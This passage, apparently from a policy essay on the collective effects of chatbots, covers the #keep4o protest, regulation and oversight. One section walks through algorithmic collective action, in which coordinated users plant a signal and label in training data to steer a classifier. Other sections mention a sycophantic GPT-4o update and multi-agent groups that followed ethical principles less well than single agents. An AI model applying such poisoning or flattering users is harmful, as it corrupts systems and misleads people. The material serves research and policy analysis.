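Users can also resist a change openly. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The strength of their attachment seems to have completely surprised OpenAI, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*.

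In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users wrote that they were grieving for a friend. One user, who treated the model as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden removal a huge blow.

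Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52 per cent also talked about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts used such strong terms, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that a developer may provoke less resistance if it gives users notice and a choice.

OpenAI did more to prepare for users' reactions the second time it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to its 2026 retirement notice, users had said that they needed time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and withdrew the model on 13 February.

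By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI doesn't specify the total, but 0.1 per cent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would be 800,000. The figure understates how many people wanted to use the model, because those on the free plan had lost access to it in August.

The second withdrawal drew more posts than the first, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Only 6,270 accounts wrote these posts, about ten each, so they represent a small and very committed group. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship with it.

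#### Attachment as a limit on control

When many people become attached to a chatbot, the collective effect can make a change hard for its developer to undo. OpenAI had presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The people who relied on GPT-4o most were probably among those with the strongest reasons to oppose its removal, so the reliance that OpenAI wanted to reduce also made the model harder to remove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this kind of attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at emotional connection can lead its users to fight its withdrawal.

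This argument shouldn't apply to everyone who protested. Some had built GPT-4o into their work, and others may have had good reasons to prefer it. A developer that treated every objection as a symptom of dependence could miss real faults in the new model.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months and influenced its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, before people had much time to get used to it. The comparison isn't exact, since many users disliked that update, but it suggests developers have more freedom to undo a change early. They could also measure attachment before setting a retirement date, for example by asking a random sample of users to try the new model for two weeks and then choose between the old model and the new one.

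### How a small group can steer a learning system

The #keep4o campaign had to persuade OpenAI, but users can sometimes influence a system without its developer's agreement by changing the data it learns from. For example, some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the algorithm won't promote the originals.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a coordinated group must be to succeed. In their basic model, a platform trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on its users' data:

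1. A fraction α of the users agree on a signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and on a label they want the classifier to give it, such as "software developer".
2. They add the signal to their own data and change their labels to the chosen one.
3. The platform trains on everyone's data together. If few other people's data contain the signal, most examples of it carry the group's label, and the classifier learns to connect the two.

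Anyone who later adds the signal then gets the chosen label with a probability of at least

S(α) = 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is the share of ordinary data in which the signal would occur anyway. If it occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary résumés and 1 in 1,000 users joins the group, the probability is at least 90 per cent. If the signal is ten times as common, a group of that size has almost no guarantee of success.

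Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. The signal was a small dash after every twentieth word. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it succeeded almost every time with less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10 per cent of the résumés in the target category, which was between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. The group could then add the target skill to the model's predictions, but couldn't reliably make it the top one.

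#### What the result assumes

The formula applies to a classifier that fits its data as well as possible. In the experiments, less thoroughly trained models were harder to steer. The formula also assumes that the platform trains on the data unaltered. If its staff noticed thousands of odd dashes, they could delete them.

The group's members must also follow the plan closely. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that poor coordination could reduce a group's success from 100 to just under 60 per cent, and that a group twice as large but four times as badly coordinated could do worse than the smaller one. Other groups can also interfere. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a second group cut the first one's success from nearly 100 to nearly 25 per cent in some cases. Such interference matters because real campaigns usually consist of several groups with different sizes and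 strategies (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, 2026).

People also need a reason to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, members receive a benefit of S(α) and pay a cost c, while everyone else gets a share γ of the same benefit for nothing. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

With a cost of 0.3 and a γ of 0.5, a self-interested person would join only if the group already succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. Above that rate, everyone has a reason to join and the group can sustain itself.

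On a platform with 100 million users, even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that larger groups can learn more about a platform's data and so choose better strategies. This may make large platforms more vulnerable.

The résumé result doesn't apply directly to chatbots. If a group gave a thumbs-up to every reply that contained a certain phrase, a developer that trained on the ratings might make the phrase more common. But developers also use other signals and can discard suspicious ratings. The theory is a better reason to check training data for coordinated behaviour than to expect that a few hundred users could change how a leading chatbot behaves.

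### Businesses that build on a model

Many people use a model through another company's product. That company accesses the model through an API (a software interface) and usually writes its own system prompt. It may also fine-tune the model or choose which version to use. A tutoring company could instruct a model never to give away answers, while the maker of a companion app could instruct the same model to be as affectionate as possible. The developer's tests on its own chatbot would not show the effects of either instruction, and changing that chatbot's system prompt would not affect either product.

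GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT shows how gradual a withdrawal can be. OpenAI made no changes to the API when it announced the retirement, so other companies could keep offering the model. On 17 February 2026, it removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but an older fixed version from November 2024 remained. Business and education customers could also keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

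Such delays give companies time to test a new version before it changes how, for example, their customer-service assistant behaves. But if the developer discovers a harmful trait in the old version, the delay also leaves people exposed to it for longer. The developer can at least set rules for these companies, close the accounts of those that break them and eventually switch the old version off.

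### Models that nobody can recall

A developer loses even that control when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People can run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it to change its behavior or remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. It also receives no logs from private copies, so it may not know how many people use the model or what they use it for.

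Releasing a model's weights makes its lasting effects harder to reverse. If OpenAI had released the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, rolling it back in ChatGPT would not have affected the copies people had downloaded. Someone who liked the flattery could have kept using that version indefinitely, and a company could have built a companion app on it.

Open weights also let users keep a model they rely on as a tool or companion after its developer retires it. Outside researchers can study a version that doesn't change during their experiment. The collective effects depend largely on how people get the model. If most of them use one popular app, its operator can correct a fault quickly, even though the original developer can't.

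### Users who leave for a rival

A cautious developer may also lose users to less cautious rivals, since people who already use several chatbots can switch easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 82 per cent of 170 active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. Of the 21 people who had switched to Google's Gemini as their main chatbot, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Anthropic's Claude. The respondents came mainly from online technology communities, so they probably switch more readily than most people. ChatGPT was also the most widely used chatbot, so most switchers would probably have come from it whatever their reasons.

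It is less clear whether people leave because a model has changed. Only 2.3 per cent of the #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Lai found few reports of people moving elsewhere. But users who had quietly moved to a rival would have had little reason to post under that hashtag.

Data on overall use are ambiguous. According to Apptopia, a company that tracks app use, ChatGPT's daily users stopped growing in early September 2025, a month after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and people opened the app less often. Platformer reported that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. But the research institute Epoch AI found that the time each user spent in ChatGPT's app was about 6 per cent higher in November than in March.

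Even if the slowdown was real, GPT-5 may not have caused it, because improvements to Gemini could have attracted people. A rival can also grow without taking users from ChatGPT. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some new models mainly replaced existing ones, while others seemed to expand the market. ChatGPT's weekly audience has also grown by about half since October 2025. There is therefore no good evidence that OpenAI lost a large share of its users for long by withdrawing GPT-4o. A developer could measure the loss directly by retiring a model for a random half of its users first and comparing how many in each half cancelled their subscriptions.

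A more cautious chatbot can reduce the total number of harmful replies even if some users leave for a less cautious rival. Suppose a chatbot gives its users 1,000 harmful replies a week, and a more cautious version would halve the rate. A tenth of its users, a random selection, leave for a rival that gives them 20 per cent more harmful replies than the old version did. The remaining users receive 450 harmful replies a week and those who left receive 120, so the total falls from 1,000 to 570.

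But the people who leave may differ from those who stay. If the tenth who left had been receiving half of the harmful replies, perhaps because they most wanted flattery, they would now receive 600 from the rival and the remaining users would receive 250. The total would be 850, a fall of only 15 per cent. The developer would see a fall of 75 per cent in its own logs, because they would no longer include the people who had left.

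## Who should assess and answer for collective effects

Developers can foresee and reverse only some collective effects, so someone has to decide how much they must investigate, who checks their findings and who pays for any harm. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

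Chatbots fit the dilemma only partly, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt within hours, while rebuilding a city's streets takes decades. But users' habits and the businesses that build on a model are harder to change, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended keeping technologies easy to correct. A chatbot developer could, for example, let users take their chat history to a rival, announce each model's retirement date at launch, and give businesses a tested way to switch versions. These steps would make mistakes easier to correct, but someone would still have to notice them.

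### Acting before, during or after a release

One reason to assess a system before release is that it is easiest to change then, when nobody depends on it. The main objection is that such assessment relies on forecasts, which are least reliable when people influence one another. A regulator that demanded proof of no harmful collective effect could never approve a chatbot, however much good it might do. Assessment is more useful for properties of the model itself, such as its political lean or its tendency to flatter, which a developer can measure fairly well before launch.

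In a staged release, the developer gives the system to more and more people and pauses at each stage to look for problems. The developer can then observe users instead of guessing what they will do, but some effects barely appear until most people have the system. Suppose a harm occurs only when both people in a conversation rely on a chatbot. If a random 10 per cent of people use it, the harm can affect only 1 per cent of pairs, a hundredth of the number it could affect if everyone used it. Detecting slow effects also requires long pauses, during which people without access miss the system's benefits and may turn to a rival.

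Under liability, a developer can release a system without permission but must pay for any harm it causes. This gives the developer a reason to use what it knows about its product, which is often more than a regulator knows. But civil courts usually require claimants to show that the product more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose that among a million teenage users, 50,000 would become depressed in a given year without chatbots and 55,000 do with them. The chance that chatbots caused any particular case would be about 9 per cent (5,000 of 55,000), so each claim would fail despite the large total harm. Statistics alone would normally be enough only if chatbots more than doubled the risk.

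A court could instead make developers pay 9 per cent of each person's loss. If several companies might be responsible, it could divide the damages by market share, as California's supreme court allowed in 1980 for the makers of DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it. But the causal link is uncertain for most collective effects of chatbots, whereas the link between DES and the daughters' cancers was well established and the claimants lacked only proof of which company had made the pills.

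Liability can also discourage research. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. A developer that measured a small harm and released the system anyway might therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that never measured it. A legal duty to make certain measurements would reduce the advantage of not measuring.

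### Strengthening institutions

Governments could also prepare the institutions that AI may disrupt. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what it calls sociopolitical risks, meaning threats to a society's ability to work out its own interests and pursue them through accountable institutions. One example is a public agency that invites comments on a proposed regulation. The effort of writing a comment used to keep the number manageable. With a chatbot, one person can send thousands of plausible comments, each of which complies with the developer's rules.

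Filters would help only partly. Suppose 500 people each write a comment, and ten others each use a chatbot to send 1,000. If the agency's filter removes 90 per cent of the chatbot comments and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine ones, it keeps 475 comments from the 500 people and 1,000 from the ten. A stricter filter would reject more genuine comments, and a more complicated submission form would favour people with time and money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend ways for people to prove that they are human without giving up their privacy.

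They also propose that each institution decide in advance which uses of AI will trigger which safeguards. A court that let AI draft internal research memos might need few safeguards. If it began using AI to recommend bail decisions, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require a human to approve each one and provide a way to appeal.

Such measures work whichever model people use, including open-weight models and models from careless developers. Their main disadvantage is that public bodies must pay for a problem others created, and the bodies with the least money may be the most exposed. They also do little about effects outside institutions, such as loneliness.

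Another objection is that societies adapt without a plan, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI leaves institutions years to adjust instead of decades. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that any particular measure will work, and a hasty rule could be hard to reverse.

### What EU law requires of ChatGPT

Of existing laws, the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to requiring an assessment of collective effects. Under Article 34, providers of very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, algorithms or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or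 foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and minors, as well as serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires providers to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the service's design.

ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, but many conversations don't use web search.

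It is unclear whether the duties cover those conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting. The Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not when the person goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for a broader reading, because Article 34 includes a service's "related systems" and the chat function could count as one. If it doesn't, the Act would not cover most of the effects that worry researchers, including sycophancy and emotional dependence.

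The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, like a social network. Stan argues that this label might have helped OpenAI avoid liability, because platform law generally protects companies from responsibility for content their users upload. A chatbot's replies, however, come from the developer's own model.

#### How far the duty reaches slow effects

Because Article 34 doesn't require a sudden incident, a gradual fall in the quality of public debate could qualify as a risk, as long as it was foreseeable or had already begun. But the article's list of risks doesn't mention employment, the loss of skills or the convergence of people's writing, though a developer might have to consider some of these under another heading. The Act covers harm to a person's well-being only if it is serious. A rise in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would hardly count as serious for one person,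 but across 100 million people it might be a public health problem.

The provider also decides, at least initially, which features are likely to have a critical impact. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it might have concluded that its update to GPT-4o needed no special assessment.

Social media platforms' record of assessing their own risks is mixed at best. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) argue that the platforms' first assessments ignored the real threats to democracy. A later review, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, examines whether companies describe risks as structural or as misuse. For example, Facebook could blame divisive posts on trolls or admit that its own formula rewarded them, but only the admission would lead it to change the formula.

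The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* finds a "sobering picture" in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. EU regulators were more positive in their first joint report on systemic risks. They identified "massive risks" but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*. However, the report relied on the platforms' own data.

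The Act provides for outside checks. Companies must pay for an annual independent audit, but they choose the auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission can also fine a company up to 6 per cent of its global annual revenue. The threat of a fine gives companies a strong incentive to publish an assessment, but a weaker incentive to look for effects that nobody else could detect.

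When several services cause a risk together, Article 45 lets the Commission invite them to agree on a code of conduct with specific commitments, regular reports and measures of success. Such a code would suit effects that similar chatbots cause together and that no developer could change much alone. But joining is voluntary, so a developer could refuse and attract users from those that joined.

### Access for outside researchers

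Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from very large services. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that independent researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, can request data already public on the service. Researchers at a recognised research institution can also apply for data that isn't public, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must protect personal data and publish their results free of charge.

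Public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social media feed, because almost all chatbot conversations are private, while anyone can see many of the posts and comments on a feed. Researchers can study ChatGPT's behaviour by sending it their own questions and recording its replies, but this doesn't show them its effect on people. To study collective effects, they would need to apply for data that isn't public, such as the results of an A/B test or figures on how often people in different countries discuss their mental health.

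Researchers apply for private data through a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it can't. That is about 16 weeks, longer than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The process is therefore too slow to catch a bad update, though it is fast enough for questions that take years to answer. Once the company receives the request, it can ask for changes, but commercial concerns aren't an automatic reason to refuse. Researchers may have to analyse sensitive data in a secure environment without taking a copy.

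Companies should publish catalogues of the data they hold, particularly data on the risks identified in their own assessments. Researchers can ask for data outside the catalogue, but it is hard to request a dataset they don't know exists. They may also struggle to get access. The Commission preliminarily found in July 2024 that X had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, and it made the same preliminary finding about TikTok and Meta in October 2025.

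Usage logs miss most of what happens outside the chat, so the most informative study might survey users and, with their consent, link their answers to their logs.

### Laws on models and companion chatbots

The *EU AI Act* (2024) regulates models as well as the products that use them. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole, so it could cover a slow effect that came from a model's most advanced capabilities. The duty to report incidents is much narrower, covering events such as a death or the breakdown of critical infrastructure.

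Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation comes closest to a collective effect, but the Code describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which would not cover a model that accidentally made everyone's essays more alike. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. These could include slow effects, but each developer has a lot of discretion over whether to study them.

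California passed two relevant laws in autumn 2025, and New York has passed laws on the same subjects. California's law on frontier developers, as enacted, requires the largest companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This excludes small harms spread across many people, such as a chatbot making ten million people slightly lonelier.

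California's law on companion chatbots addresses harm to individual users. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts could reveal a slow trend, but they would also change with the number of users and with how well operators detect suicidal thoughts.

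### Whether aligning each model is enough

Much of the effort to make AI safe goes into alignment, making a model act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that even if every model is aligned, a society that uses many of them may not get the results it wants. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who built groups of agents from models that had learned to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The groups met business goals better than single agents did but followed the ethical principles less well.

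Großmann acknowledges that none of the cited studies showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents' failures might therefore come from flaws in each model that only became visible in a group. The cover-letter example is a clearer case, because the chatbot does exactly what each applicant wants, but applicants as a group gain nothing.

A defender of alignment could reply that a truly aligned chatbot would also consider other applicants' interests, but it is unclear what it should do about them. If it deliberately wrote a weaker letter, it would betray its user, and other applicants could use a different chatbot anyway. Großmann also objects that if every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the word no longer describes a property that anyone can test. The standard for alignment may shift too, because AI can change the values by which people later judge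 it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, but sycophancy is a fault in the model, and fixing it would probably prevent some harm to society. OpenAI can reduce it in ChatGPT far more easily than every school, court and family can learn to resist it. Changes to institutions matter most when each reply is acceptable on its own but the replies together cause harm, as with the flood of public comments.

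### Whether developers should steer society

Some people think developers shouldn't be answerable for collective effects at all, because many other people's choices, such as how employers read cover letters and whom voters believe, come between a model's reply and a change in society. Großmann discusses a related view, that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on people and institutions, and replies that institutions also change in response to AI.

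Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies build a product together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, an outside service wrongly detects a crisis, and a language model replies as if the crisis were real. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each supplier can see and control only its own part, so perhaps none of them noticed the problem.

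These are good reasons not to hold a developer liable for every change that follows a release. But the developer of a popular chatbot chooses its defaults, sees its logs and can alter it within a day. It is also the only organisation that can easily give different versions to random groups of users. It is therefore reasonable to hold the developer responsible for measuring the effects it could find and acting on those it could reduce, even if others share the blame.

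A separate objection is that developers have no right to steer society, even towards good ends. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that developers already decide alone which values their models follow. When a government buys such a model, some authority over how officials reason about policy passes from elected politicians to a company's staff. Making developers more answerable in law for the state of public debate also gives them more reason to influence it. A company required to reduce polarisation, for instance, would first have to decide which disagreements were healthy.

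A developer can't avoid influencing public opinion by doing nothing, because every model has some default lean. But it can measure and publish that lean, offer users several defaults, and avoid using its influence to pursue a political outcome. These steps are easier to justify than trying to move public opinion to where the company thinks it should be. Reducing a fault such as flattery is also less controversial than promoting a view on taxes, although people will disagree about some cases in between.

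Public bodies could decide which effects matter and how much risk is acceptable, while developers measure the effects and choose the technical remedy. This would give the goals more legitimacy, but a government could also pressure a developer to favour its policies. Großmann discusses a proposal to base a model's values on principles that a fair process produces, and points out that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

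Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public institutions run several models, compare their answers and keep the ability to change supplier. This would weaken any one company's influence but do less to restore a variety of views, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Whoever sets the goals, outsiders need some way to check what a developer claims to know. OpenAI has already scored some of its own forecasts of misbehaviour. A regulator could require every large developer to publish forecasts before each release, including some about people, and to score them afterwards. A common score is

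(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 10 per cent chance that heavy users will report significantly more loneliness within a year. If they do, it scores 0.81, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

A developer could score badly on one forecast through bad luck, but a poor average over a hundred forecasts would be good evidence that it doesn't understand its systems' effects on people. A developer could still improve its average by choosing easy questions, so outsiders should choose some of the questions. Long holdouts, in which some users keep the old version of a system, could help measure the outcomes, particularly if they covered whole towns or regions. An outside body could run the surveys so that the developer didn't control both the forecast and the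 measurement of the result.

### Reports from the public

Forecasts and planned experiments cover only the effects that somebody thought to ask about. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find others. People report problems with a particular AI system, an administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or a rollback.

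Two American reporting systems show why searching for patterns matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a database of complaints about banks and passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in it. By contrast, health agencies monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System for problems that people report unusually often. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccinations. Later analysis of the system's reports helped show that the additional risk was concentrated in younger men.

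Social media served as an informal reporting system for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Many people could produce a funny example in seconds, and the posts spread quickly. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, which described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. These threads led to magazine articles but no comparable action from OpenAI. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's response also depended on how easily each problem could go viral. Under a formal reporting scheme, problems that affect few people or don't spread easily on social media would get more attention.

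Reports can also reveal gradual changes. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have detected the increase almost as it happened. But the posts don't show how common such use was, or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

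#### What reports would miss

The number of reports depends on people's willingness to send them as well as on the number of problems. If a fault affects 1,000 people and 2 per cent report it, the administrator receives 20 reports. If a newspaper then covers the fault and 6 per cent report it, the total rises to 60, even though the fault still affects 1,000 people. An administrator could contact a random sample of users to estimate how many problems go unreported.

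People must also notice a problem before they can report it. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no complaint, but a worried partner might, so Dai and colleagues suggest that some schemes accept reports from friends and family. Nobody would report that their prose had become slightly more like everyone else's. Public reporting is best at finding unexpected harms that are obvious to someone. Finding the rest would also require surveys or experiments.

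A developer that runs its own reporting scheme can check reports against its logs and fix faults, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but may know little more than what people send it. In a study by Mozilla, people used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Videos recommended by YouTube made up a disproportionate share of the reports, and the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

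### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a developer could check whether the developer had acted on such reports. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

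This access could solve one of the main problems with voluntary reporting, which is that outsiders don't know what a company has left out. For example, an embedded evaluator could find out whether staff had seen a worrying A/B test result and launched the update anyway. But these organisations are best known for testing what models can do, whether they deceive people and how they work internally. Studying loneliness or public opinion takes different skills, and an evaluator could do it only if its agreed scope included user data.

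The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while these evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they assess. A developer could end or narrow the agreement after an unwelcome report, although doing so would attract attention.

To cover collective effects, a developer could add social scientists and public health researchers to the embedded teams. These researchers would need to see the results of all large A/B tests, including abandoned ones, and have a say in which outcomes the company measures. They would also need permission to publish average effects on users without revealing how the model works. A regulator could legally require this access so that it didn't depend on the developer's goodwill.
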